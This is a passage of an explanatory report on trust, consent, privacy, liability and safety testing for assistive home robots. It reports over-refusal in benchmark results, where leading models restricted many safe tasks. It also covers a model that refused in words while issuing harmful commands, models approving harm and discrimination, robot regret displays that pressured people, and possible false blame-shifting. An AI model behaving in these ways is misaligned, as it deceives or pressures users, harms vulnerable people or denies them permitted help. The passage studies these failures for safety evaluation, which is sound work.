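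People rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* reports that 89.4 per cent of participants followed the robot's instructions. The figure probably counts requests, because 143 of the 160 requests is 89.4 per cent, while 89.4 per cent of the 40 participants is not a whole number. People's willingness to comply also depended on whether they could undo the action.

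When the researchers asked for reasons, 65 per cent of participants gave answers such as that they had simply followed instructions, and 20 per cent mentioned the experiment itself. Some thought of the robot as an extension of the researcher. Someone who pours juice into a plant because researchers seem to want it may not do the same at home. Salem and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that an ethics board is unlikely to approve a test with real danger. They still worry that someone with dementia could take an overdose if a faulty robot repeated a medication reminder.

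Direct replications of these two experiments are hard to find, and newer studies have more mixed results. In *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when it messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), 50 young men talked and made joint decisions with Pepper, the humanoid from the CARESSES trial. When it interrupted them or pushed illogical suggestions, they trusted it less and also took its advice less often. Perhaps people resist a faulty robot more easily when they are discussing a decision with it than when it gives them instructions.

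The article's title overstates its results. Errors damaged trust whether Pepper gestured and nodded or stayed still. But with the animated robot, two brain regions involved in noticing broken expectations and working out others' intentions became more active and more closely coordinated. The researchers think people saw the animated robot's errors as social offences and the still robot's errors as mechanical.

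People's trust also depends on what kind of mistake they see. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before and after the first video, participants bet $2 on the robot or a coin toss and said how confident they were. The bet and the confidence rating were combined into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

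| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Failed to grip the bottle | −3.40 |
| Froze | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 |

The differences just missed the researchers' threshold for strong evidence, but the pattern is worrying for a robot that acts on guesses. A robot that misreads someone's goal usually moves smoothly but handles the wrong object, and this kind of failure reduced trust the least. In the flask video, 42 per cent of participants thought the robot had succeeded, even though the bottle was still on the table. The woman could likewise think the robot had succeeded if it confidently handed her the wrong box of pills.

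### When unrequested help is welcome

A robot that can guess what someone wants can help before being asked. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), 14 of 20 participants preferred asking a person for help to receiving it unasked, although they often found asking difficult. They were more open to a robot that offered help, and 11 thought it would be useful. Nine worried that it would step in too quickly, and six said that prompt help can be annoying. One participant said an expert would want the robot to wait longer, which probably applies to a woman making tea in a kitchen she has used for decades.

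*Control Without Control* (2026) describes a feeding robot, WAFFLE, that works out when someone is ready for the next bite. People could feel in control without giving a command when the robot's behaviour matched what they were naturally doing. They felt less in control when a bite came too early, or when they thought they had to sit unnaturally still so the robot wouldn't misread them. Some people still wanted to give a deliberate signal.

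Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, studied the loss of control more directly. Sense of agency is the feeling that one's own actions are changing things in the world. Twenty-four people used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards objects, and the system blended their command with its own:

movement = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

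At α = 0 the person steers alone, and at α = 1 the robot chooses the direction. Suppose someone pushes the arm straight ahead while the robot is set to go 60 degrees to the right. The arm moves about 14 degrees to the right of her push when α is 0.25, and 30 degrees to the right when α is 0.5. Higher values of α improved performance but reduced people's sense of agency. The researchers suggest continuously estimating part of that loss from the angle between the person's command and the actual movement, so a robot could perhaps give back some control before the person gets frustrated.

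Collier and colleagues also cite a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries. The robot took much less effort to use when it was fully autonomous, but on average participants were more satisfied when they controlled it themselves. The study matters because most of the evidence on control comes from people who don't need a robot's help.

Who instructs a robot may matter more than how much it does by itself. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people aged 18 to 34 to imagine four household robots. In their model, the sense of agency on a five-point scale was about 0.9 points lower for a robot the user had taught than for one she steered herself, 1.9 points lower for an autonomous robot programmed by its manufacturer, and 2.0 points lower for one steered by a remote professional. The survey was small and nobody used the robots, but it suggests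 that people mind a robot acting alone much less if it does what they taught it.

Participants also wanted more control when the risks were high, such as when a robot prepared a snack for a child with allergies. In the flat, the robot could put out a mug after the evening news without being asked, if the woman had taught it to do so. If it guessed wrong, she would only have to put the mug away. Opening the pill box unasked would be much riskier, even if the robot were equally confident.

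### Marking the doubtful guesses

A robot can make overtrust less likely by showing which of its guesses are doubtful. Suppose it makes 100 guesses and 10 are wrong. Someone who checks 20 of them at random will catch about 2 of the errors. If the robot marks 20 guesses as doubtful and 8 of the errors are among them, someone who checks those 20 will catch 8.

She can also use the marks to judge how far to trust the unmarked guesses. Of the marked guesses, 40 per cent are wrong, compared with 2 of the remaining 80, or 2.5 per cent. Without the marks, she would know only that each guess has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, which is too high for most of them and far too low for the doubtful ones.

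Unreliable marks can be worse than none. If the 20 marked guesses are no more likely to be wrong than the other 80, checking them catches only about 2 errors, and she may now trust the unmarked ones too much. This is a risk with language models. The models that Derner tested gave the same answer ten times out of ten to most instructions, so a robot that marked a guess only when its answers disagreed might mark very few of its mistakes.

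Even with good marks, 2 errors get through, so the robot should have every guess about medicine checked, however confident it is. Someone also has to be able to do the checking. If the woman can't remember whether she took her tablet, a warning that the robot is unsure won't help her much, so it would need to go to a nurse or pharmacist.

Robinette and his colleagues drew a similar lesson from the evacuation. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes their conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". Some people like a robot that admits doubt, though a manufacturer might fear that it will put customers off. *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025) describes a robot on a city street that asked passers-by for help when it was uncertain. Nine people enjoyed helping it, and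 one said having some control over the robot made them feel safer. Helping a robot once on the street, however, is more enjoyable than helping one at home every night.

### Explanations and apologies

After a mistake, a robot can apologise, explain what happened, promise to do better or deny fault. Naderi and colleagues tested apologies with 30 people who worked with a four-legged robot on tasks based on construction work. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall and counted the bricks left in storage. After a failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

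This restored 44 per cent of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38 per cent in the counting task. For example, if someone's trust had fallen from 80 to 55 points, a 44 per cent recovery would raise it to 66. Most of the improvement came from ratings of how the robot communicated, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly. That seems reasonable, since an apology is not evidence that the robot will count better next time.

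*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites Esterwood and Robert's finding that after three violations of trust, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restores a robot's trustworthiness. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a robot loses more trust by breaking a promise than by failing after a simpler kind of repair, and denying fault can be worse than saying nothing. A robot therefore shouldn't promise to read the woman's reach correctly tomorrow if it can't be sure that it will.

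Findings differ on whether a robot should take the blame for its errors. *WSM-Aware HRI* describes studies in which apologies that accepted responsibility worked well. But *Temporal Trust Recovery Through Explanation* (2025) cites an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot strayed from the route a person had given it, and blaming outside factors restored the most trust. A company that cared only about restoring trust might therefore program its robots to blame outside factors, such as poor lighting, whatever the real cause. The explanation should match what caused the error, because a false one makes people worse at judging how far to trust the robot.

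A useful explanation also gives the person information they can act on. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) includes a sample explanation in which a delivery robot says that a smudge on its cameras confused it and that a staff member has cleaned the lens. In the flat, the robot might say, "I brought the pill box because you usually take a tablet at eight. Did you want the kettle?" The woman would then know which assumption to correct.

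A robot's displays of regret can put pressure on people. Robohub describes a humanoid robot, BERT2, that dropped an egg and showed human-like regret. Many participants then hesitated to say no to it, apparently because they expected more distress. One complained of emotional blackmail and another lied to it. If a robot makes a sad face after spilling a cup of tea, the woman could find it harder to refuse her tablet an hour later.

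Sometimes the robot can regain trust just by doing the task properly. Violette and colleagues found that after two more videos of the robot succeeding, 95 per cent of participants bet on it with at least moderate confidence, although it had never apologised. But this relies on people remembering the robot's record. The woman may forget its mistakes by the next morning, so each of three errors in a week might feel to her like the first. Her daughter or nurse would need to see a count of the errors and decide which tasks the robot should stop doing.

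### Consenting to a social robot

Telling someone how a robot works may not be enough to let her decide freely whether to live with it. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) base this argument on informed consent, the standard that doctors and researchers must meet before they treat or study someone. The person must understand what she is agreeing to and decide for herself. They think social robots interfere with both.

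Robots are easy to misunderstand because they seem to have abilities and feelings that they lack. A robot that keeps its eyes on someone seems to be paying attention when it may only be tracking a face. Explaining this doesn't stop people from reacting. People attribute emotions even to abstract shapes moving on a screen, and Berzuk and colleagues think the tendency has biological roots. The deception objection is about whether comfort based on such a reaction is good for someone, but the consent problem arises even if it is.

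Robots interfere with the decision through social pressure. In one experiment that Berzuk and colleagues describe, people did a boring task and knew they could stop at any time. When they tried to, a robot urged them to carry on, and almost half obeyed. Some participants said they obeyed because they thought the robot couldn't respond to anything unexpected. They made allowances for it as a machine, even while feeling the pressure they would feel from a person.

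But more than half of the participants did stop, so most could resist the pressure. People also cry at films without losing the ability to decide whether to watch one. Berzuk and colleagues accept that much of a robot's influence may be harmless. They are most concerned about its influence on whether people interact with the robot at all.

They propose two goals for designers. The first is to reduce the gap between what a robot can do and what people think it can do. A robot that closes its eyes but keeps watching through another camera fails to do this. The second is to preserve people's ability to make their own decisions, which a robot undermines if it can hand someone an object but can't take it back, because the person has to keep it. In the flat, the robot should accept a refusal without looking hurt. Someone with nothing to gain could also ask the woman from time to time whether she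 still wants the robot, preferably while it is switched off in another room.

### What the robot learns about the household

A robot has to know a lot about the people it lives with to guess well what they need. The earlier estimate that the woman probably wanted the kettle relied on a record of what she does most evenings. To interpret her tears, the robot might need to know when her husband died. Over a few months it could learn when she sleeps, who visits and how often she forgets things, which is information an insurer or a burglar might use. Deleting the records would protect her privacy but make the robot's guesses worse.

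People seem to want a say before a robot passes such information on. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) reports when 200 participants wanted a robot to ask permission to share personal information. One hundred wanted it to ask both in advance and at the time, 99 only in advance, in private, and one only at the time. Someone with memory loss may not remember agreeing in advance, so the robot should also tell her just before it sends a message.

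Most participants thought of the coaching robot as belonging to the coach or a third party. The woman might similarly suspect that the robot in her flat works for her daughter or its maker. She should be able to find out what information the robot sends and to whom. Her daughter might get a message if she falls, her nurse might get a list of missed doses, and the manufacturer might get a report that a motor is overheating. None of these requires a video of her crying. By default, the robot should report to her, and anyone else should need a specific reason to receive information.

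Remote operators make this more sensitive. The 1X employees who will guide NEO through difficult chores need to see through its cameras. Participants in Yang and colleagues' survey considered how much they trusted such an operator when choosing between robots. Someone might be happy to undress in front of a machine but not a stranger wearing a headset, and the robot looks the same either way.

Danaher calls it hidden state deception when a robot appears to lack an ability it has. Berzuk and colleagues report that he considers this the most serious kind of deception because people let their guard down. A robot with a silent observer behind its cameras deceives people this way unless it makes the observer obvious. It could announce the observer by name and keep a light on throughout the session. The woman should also be able to end the session, even if her daughter booked it.

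### Who answers for a wrong guess

Suppose the robot misreads the woman's reach, brings the pill box and encourages her to take a second heart tablet, and she ends up in hospital. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, say that rules for humanoids need to cover under whose authority a robot acts and what happens when it fails. In this case, both questions could involve several people, since the maker trained the model, the daughter chose the settings, and a doctor may have left an old dose in the care plan.

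Berzuk and colleagues examine this under Canadian law, which shares much with British and American law. They start with *Donoghue v Stevenson*, in which a woman drank ginger beer from a bottle containing a decomposed snail. The court decided that manufacturers owe consumers reasonable care even without a contract. Some businesses owe more, such as bars, which have to take steps to keep customers safe because they profit from selling them something that impairs their judgement. Berzuk and colleagues think companies that use social cues to lower people's guard should face a similar standard.

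It is harder to tell whether a maker is at fault for a robot's wrong guess than for a defect such as a snail in a bottled drink, because a robot can guess wrong while working exactly as intended. The maker is more clearly at fault if it let the robot act on an uncertain guess when a mistake could put someone in hospital.

Otherwise, responsibility should fall on whoever had control. If the daughter turned off the limit on reminders after a clear warning, some of the blame is hers. If the doctor's dose was wrong, the robot's inference may not have been the problem. The woman shouldn't be blamed for trusting a machine that someone installed because she forgets things. Companies may still try to shift blame onto customers through take-it-or-leave-it contracts, and Berzuk and colleagues note that courts tend not to interfere with bad contracts.

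To establish who was at fault, investigators would need a log of what the robot detected, which goals it considered, how confident it was and who had changed its settings. The log would also record the woman's private life in detail. It could be encrypted and kept in the flat, with entries deleted after a few weeks. If something went wrong, she or someone acting for her could release the entries from the relevant hour.

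## Testing a robot before it works among people

A log helps investigators after a robot has hurt someone. To find the mistakes sooner, a maker can test the robot in four stages, each more realistic and more expensive than the one before:

1. Scenario questions: the planner model answers questions about written, pictured or filmed situations.
2. Simulation: the software controls a virtual robot in a virtual room.
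3. Supervised physical trials: a real robot does the task while someone stands ready to stop it.
4. Monitored use: the robot works in real homes, with limits on its tasks and a record of its errors.

A bad result at any stage is a good reason to stop. A good result only shows that the next stage is worth trying.

### Questions about danger

The first ASIMOV benchmark mostly tested whether a model could tell that an instruction broke a rule. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces its successor, ASIMOV-2.0, which tests whether models understand how people get hurt and what a particular robot can safely do. Many of the scenarios are based on reports from American emergency departments. In one report, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to identify the most likely injury and its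 severity, then judge how a proposed action, telling the grandmother at once, would change the danger.

Five people answered the same questions about each scenario, and the researchers removed scenarios on which they disagreed too much. The main results, for models available around September 2025, were:

| Material | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 319 written scenarios | Name the likeliest injury | 92.3% correct on average for three leading models |
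| The same scenarios | Judge the effect of an action | 74% correct at best |
| The same scenarios | Judge how severe the injury would be after the action | 66% correct at best |
| 287 generated videos | Find the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury | Off by 0.75 seconds on average at best |
| 164 generated images | Point only to objects the robot can safely handle | Broke the robot's limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

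The models were therefore much better at recognising a danger than at judging what to do about it. A robot using one of these models might recognise that a kettle can scald someone but misjudge whether moving it would help. The models were also worse at recognising risks in videos of a danger developing than in text. Accuracy was 27 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5.

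In the image test, the researchers might tell a model that its robot can lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with both, then ask it to point to everything the robot can lift. The model failed if it pointed to even one forbidden object. Models often violated limits they had just been given, but the failure rates don't show how often a robot would make this mistake in an ordinary kitchen, because the researchers kept only images that contained a forbidden object. Training one of Google's robotics models on 200 more examples gave it the lowest failure rate of all, without making its pointing significantly less accurate.

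The smaller, faster models that a robot could run on its own hardware generally did worse. GPT-5 mini, for example, was 20 per cent less accurate than GPT-5 at naming the most likely injury. Manufacturers therefore have to test the exact model that will run on the robot, including any smaller model that takes over when the connection fails.

### The results for Gemini Robotics ER 2

Google DeepMind reported large improvements when it released its current planner in July 2026. In the company's developer post, Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, say that after the planner had stopped a humanoid for someone nearby, it let the robot resume only once the area was clear. The post presents the safety scores in a chart, and Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a software company's blog post, gives these figures from it:

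| Model | Following safety instructions | Human proximity (1 metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |

Google DeepMind built the winning model and also ran the comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing. The older planner, ER 1.6, failed about half of each test, and developers could use it in robots until this summer.

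A score of 93 per cent for detecting people nearby isn't high enough for a robot to rely on that detection alone. Google DeepMind's earlier safety page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, describes human detection in the previous generation of models as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The page compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Suppose the planner misses 7 per cent of people who come too close, and a separate sensor misses 1 per cent. If the misses are independent, both fail in only 0.07 per cent of cases. But if both rely on the same camera, a dark kitchen could make both fail at once.

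The July release also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the planner while it directs the vision-language-action model. According to Parada, the benchmark measures whether the planner refuses unsafe steps, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. In the flat, the planner might have to refuse to swing a full kettle past the woman's face, predict that the robot can't reach the top shelf, and ask the pharmacist about an unfamiliar tablet.

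The launch posts leave the ASIMOV-Agentic scores to Google DeepMind's separate safety report. They therefore support the claim that the company tests for these abilities, but not any claim about how well the planner performs on them. The benchmark is public, so other researchers can run it. *ARC* (2026) calls it necessary but insufficient because it tests a model's behaviour without settling what a specific robot may do at a specific site. The paper promotes its own certification scheme, but the point is sound, because a planner that is safe with a small tabletop arm may not be safe with a humanoid that can fall on someone.

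### Choosing between stopping, asking and carrying on

In a more recent test, *EmbodiSafety* (2026), Cui, Zhao and colleagues showed 16 models 1,092 single images and 540 image sequences, all taken from generated videos. They are university researchers who didn't build any of the leading models they compared. For each single image, the model had to choose whether to go ahead, go ahead with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences, where something might already have gone wrong, it could also try to recover by itself or call a person.

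A response counted as correct only if the model chose the right type of response, identified the danger and proposed a workable next step. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did all three for 56.1 per cent of the images and 61.5 per cent of the sequences. For the images, it chose the right type of response 72.6 per cent of the time, and it also identified the danger correctly in 69.6 per cent of cases. Most of the remaining failures came from the next step it proposed. When three experts labelled a sample of the images without seeing the answers, their majority vote matched the official type of response 94 per cent of the time, so unclear questions aren't the main cause of the models' mistakes.

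When the strongest models were wrong, they were usually too cautious. Opus 5.5 went ahead with the task in only 4.6 per cent of the images that called for a refusal, a question or a precaution, but it restricted or refused 49.2 per cent of the tasks that were safe as they stood. A robot that behaved like this would be tiresome to live with, and its owner might look for ways to turn off its precautions.

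Models with similar overall scores can make different kinds of errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.8 per cent on the images, and Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, scored 37.3 per cent. But Qwen wrongly went ahead in 64.7 per cent of the cases that needed an intervention, compared with 1.2 per cent for Gemini. Gemini wrongly held back in 75.4 per cent of the safe cases, compared with 1.9 per cent for Qwen. Someone choosing a robot to work among people should want to see both error rates.

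Cui and colleagues then trained Qwen on 40,000 safety examples. Its score on the sequences rose from 13.1 to 27.4 per cent, and it no longer went ahead when it shouldn't. But it also held back in 71.9 per cent of the safe cases and called for human help too early, when it could have recovered by itself.

### Discrimination and harmful requests

These benchmarks mostly test whether a robot would hurt someone by accident. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would treat some people worse than others or help a user hurt someone on purpose.

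Researchers tested models for discrimination by giving them typical robot tasks, such as choosing a facial expression, deciding how close to come to someone or choosing whom to rescue, and varying the description of the person. The models labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people as untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people. A robot with this bias could keep its distance from a disabled person without saying anything offensive, and the person might never find out why.

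The researchers also asked models whether harmful tasks were acceptable and feasible for a robot. Every model approved at least one that could seriously harm someone. Models accepted instructions to take away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane, and some accepted using a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers. Taking someone's cane is an especially useful test because it sounds like an ordinary request to fetch something. A model that screens only for violent words could approve it, even though the person may be unable to get out of a chair without the cane.

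The models in this study are now old, and they answered in text without controlling a robot. The leading models in *EmbodiSafety* almost never went ahead with a harmful request, but many smaller ones did. RoboBrain2.0-7B, a model built for robots, went ahead with 83.5 per cent of the harmful requests in the image sequences. *EmbodiSafety* doesn't report whether models treat people differently according to who they are, so its results can't show that the discrimination has gone.

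A maker could test for discrimination by repeating the same scene and changing only the person. If a woman says her chest hurts, the robot should call for help just as quickly whether or not her file mentions dementia. It should also give her account of a missing tablet as much weight as her daughter's.

### Why a right answer is not a right action

A test that examines only what a language model says can miss harmful commands it produces for a robot. In *BadRobot* (2024), Zhang and colleagues reported cases in which a model verbally declined a harmful instruction but still produced the commands for the robot to follow it.

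Even when the words and commands agree, the robot still has to notice the danger in time and move correctly. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 identified key moments in videos, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 per cent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If a kettle pours 50 millilitres a second, stopping 0.96 seconds after the cup is full spills almost 50 millilitres of boiling water.

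A robot may fail to carry out a good plan. According to Utomo, Google DeepMind's humanoid picked things up from a table in 68.4 per cent of attempts and from the floor in 45.7 per cent. If a planner chose the right object 98 per cent of the time, a robot with that success rate at the table would complete the whole task about 67 per cent of the time. The risk from a failed grasp depends on the object, since a dropped kettle could hurt someone and a dropped sock would not.

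The moral Turing test has a similar problem. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed the idea in 2000, adapting Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. A machine would pass the moral version if a judge who questioned it about ethics couldn't reliably tell it from a person. Arnold and Scheutz argued in *Against the moral Turing test* (2016) that this is the wrong standard. They gave several reasons:

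- The test rewards imitation, so a machine can pass by deceiving the judge.
- A convincing answer can come from poor reasoning.
- People often behave badly, so a machine that only matches them may do worse than it could. A robot that remembers every dose shouldn't imitate a forgetful carer.

They proposed verification instead. Designers would make the robot's reasoning open to inspection so that people could check beforehand how it was likely to act and hold someone accountable if it acted differently. Arkin's governor, which can report which prohibition blocked an action, comes close to this standard. A large neural network doesn't, because nobody can yet reliably identify the reasons for its decisions.

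The argument against using a conversation as the final test is strong, but comparing a machine's answers with those of thoughtful people is still useful. The comparison takes little effort and can reveal a gross error, such as approving the removal of someone's cane. It can't show that a robot that gives good answers will also behave well when its arm is already moving and the woman in front of it is crying.

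### What a simulation can show

Simulation lets engineers repeatedly test dangerous mistakes, such as spilling boiling water on a person, without hurting anyone. They can also test situations that become dangerous only partway through a task. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that early tests focused on whether a robot would refuse a hazardous instruction. In household tasks, the instruction is often harmless and the danger develops while the robot works. For example, if a tea towel falls onto a hot hob and catches fire while the robot is making tea, the robot needs to respond to the fire, not just stop making tea.

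Someone or something has to judge whether each simulated attempt succeeded, and the judge may be wrong. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of 13 systems that used vision-language models to detect failures in robot handling tasks. The best scored 0.77 on a scale where guessing gives about 0.5. In another study the paper describes, about a quarter of the failed attempts involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. Similarly, a robot could pass a simulated medicine task because the pill box reached the table, even if the wrong compartment was open.

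Results from a simulation may not carry over to a real robot either. According to Utomo, ER 2 scored 42.9 per cent when it directed a simulated robot, 60 per cent with a real one and 74 per cent when a person carried out its instructions by remote control. The simulation made the planner look worse than it was, but a simulation could easily make a robot look better than it is if the simulated person never trips, changes her mind or pulls the cup away.

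### How many trials are enough

In the first physical trials, the robot should carry cold water and dummy pills, with staff playing the person it helps. Volunteers can come next, and then people like those who will live with it, always with someone holding a stop button. The robot needs very many of these trials because it makes so many movements in ordinary use.

The robot in Rachman and colleagues' example makes 100 errors a day. If only one in 1,000 of those errors were dangerous, it would make a dangerous error every ten days on average. The chance of an error also grows with the number of movements in a task. If making tea takes 20 movements and each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the robot makes tea without an error only 82 per cent of the time.

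Suppose a maker wants to show that the robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be:

0.9999ⁿ

A maker needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 trials. A robot that failed at that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. The number of failure-free trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. If the robot fails once during testing, the total rises to about 47,000 trials.

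A laboratory robot that picks up a cup once a minute for eight hours a day can complete 30,000 trials in about two months, which is manageable. A robot that offers one tablet each evening in a single flat would need 82 years. A thousand such robots could complete the trials in a month, but this would expose a thousand people to robots whose failure rate was still unknown.

By the same arithmetic, a benchmark can prove little about rare failures. A model that answered all 319 written scenarios in ASIMOV-2.0 correctly could still have a true failure rate of about 0.9 per cent. Even that estimate assumes that the scenarios are a fair sample of what happens in a home, but the researchers deliberately chose unusual injuries.

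The trials also have to resemble real use. Thirty thousand successes with an engineer whose hands are steady don't show that the robot will manage with a person who has a tremor. A new version of the model may fail in new ways, so a maker that updates its robots every month can't simply combine trials from different versions. Simple safety stops are easier to test because they have fewer parts and rarely change, which is another reason to keep them separate from the planner.

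### Monitored use and documented incidents

Some failures will appear only in real homes. For the first months, a maker could let a robot handle only light objects and record each time someone stops it, corrects it or moves out of its way. Before selling the robots, the maker should decide which events will lead it to stop the robots from doing a task, because after the sale it will be tempted to explain those events away.

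Google DeepMind's model card for its planner, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, such as healthcare, or in other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. This seems to rule out using the planner to handle a frail woman's heart tablets, as the robot in the flat does, however well the planner scored on the company's tests.

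Known injuries come mostly from simpler machines. In November 2023, an industrial robot at a produce-sorting centre in South Korea crushed to death a man who was inspecting it. News reports said it had apparently mistaken him for a box of vegetables. In July 2022, a chess-playing robot in Moscow gripped and broke a seven-year-old boy's finger after he reached for the board too soon. Sergey Smagin, vice-president of the Russian Chess Federation, said that the boy had apparently broken safety rules. This is a poor defence of a machine that plays with children, because they predictably reach out too early.

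In 2016, a security robot weighing about 136 kilograms knocked down a toddler in a Californian shopping centre. The boy's parents said the robot kept moving and ran over his foot, while its maker said the boy had run into the robot. A reliable log would have helped settle the dispute.

Humanoids have a much shorter record. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at the American company Figure, claimed in a lawsuit that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure rejected his allegations. Very few humanoids have worked in homes, so the lack of known deaths there is little evidence that they are safe.

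### Standards and law

ISO 13482, an international standard from 2014, covers personal care robots that move around and fetch things, support someone's body, or carry a person. Makers who follow it should identify hazards such as crushing, falling and unexpected movement, and remove them through the design where possible. Where they can't, they should add protective measures such as speed limits and stops, and warn users about any remaining risks. The standard is voluntary and doesn't apply to medical devices, which have their own rules. Standards bodies have been working on a revision that covers service robots more broadly, and on separate rules for robots that have to balance, because an emergency stop that cuts the power can make a two-legged robot fall over.

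In the European Union, the Machinery Directive of 2006 still governs most robots in late 2026. The Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027. For machines with self-learning safety functions, an outside body will have to assess the design before the maker can sell it. The regulation also contains several requirements that suit a home robot:

- A machine that shares space with people must take account of the psychological stress it may cause them, as well as the danger of contact.
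- Where relevant, a machine with some autonomy should respond to people appropriately and tell them what it is going to do and why.
- A machine with autonomous or self-learning behaviour mustn't act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Software that makes safety decisions must keep a record of them for a year.

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit someone's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. That might cover a robot that wore down a forgetful woman until she made a ruinous purchase. The act also bans most emotion recognition at work, so a robot in a care home generally can't monitor the staff's feelings. It doesn't ban a robot from reading a woman's emotions in her own flat, but since August 2026 people have had a right to know when such a system is operating.

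The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems and include managing risks, keeping logs, allowing human oversight and being suitably accurate. The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include emotion recognition, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers also debated whether AI in machinery should follow the AI Act directly or equivalent rules under the Machinery Regulation, so a robot's maker has to check both laws.

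These rules leave most of the quality of care untested. A robot could keep within its force limits, announce every movement and store a perfect log while offering the same tablet ten times in an evening. The rules come closest to covering this when they mention psychological stress, but they set no acceptable level and give no way to measure it in someone who may not remember the evening. They also don't require a maker to show that the robot can tell pain from stubbornness, or that people are less lonely after six months with it.

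A test of a robot's care could start with giving medication. People with mild memory loss would refuse a dummy pill from the robot for reasons such as pain, tiredness or a change in the prescription. Observers would record how often the robot asked again, whether it found out the reason, whom it told and how the person felt the next morning. Experienced carers would face the same refusals for comparison. The trial would be slow and fairly expensive, and its results would depend on how good those carers were.
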